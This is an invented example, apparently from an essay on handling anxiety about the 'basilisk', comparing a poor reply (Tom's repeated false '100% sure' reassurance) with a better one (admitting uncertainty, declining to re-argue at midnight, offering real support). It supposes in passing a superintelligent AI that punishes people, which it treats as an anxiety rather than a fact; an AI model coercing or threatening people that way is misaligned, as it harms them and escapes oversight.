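In an invented example, Leah has slept badly for two weeks because of the basilisk. Her brother Tom has already explained that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. At midnight she writes to ask what would happen if the AI punished only a few people, chosen at random.

In the poor version, Tom answers the question with three paragraphs about why even rare punishments would waste resources, and ends with "I'm 100% sure you're safe, so stop thinking about it." Leah feels better for twenty minutes. When she then asks how he can be 100% sure about a superintelligence, and whether having thought of random punishments has made things worse for her, Tom starts writing another three paragraphs.

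In the better version, he writes, "I've told you what I think and I haven't changed my mind. If I answer this one, I think you'll have another by morning. It sounds like you've had a miserable two weeks." Leah asks whether that means he can't rule it out. "No, I can't," he replies. "I'm not going to go through it again tonight, but I'll come round tomorrow, and we can find someone for you to talk to about the worrying."

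Leah may be annoyed with him and may ask somebody else. Tom's reply would also be a bad answer to a student who asked the same question out of interest after a lecture. That student has found a weakness in the simplest form of the bluffing objection, and Tom should go through the numbers with them.
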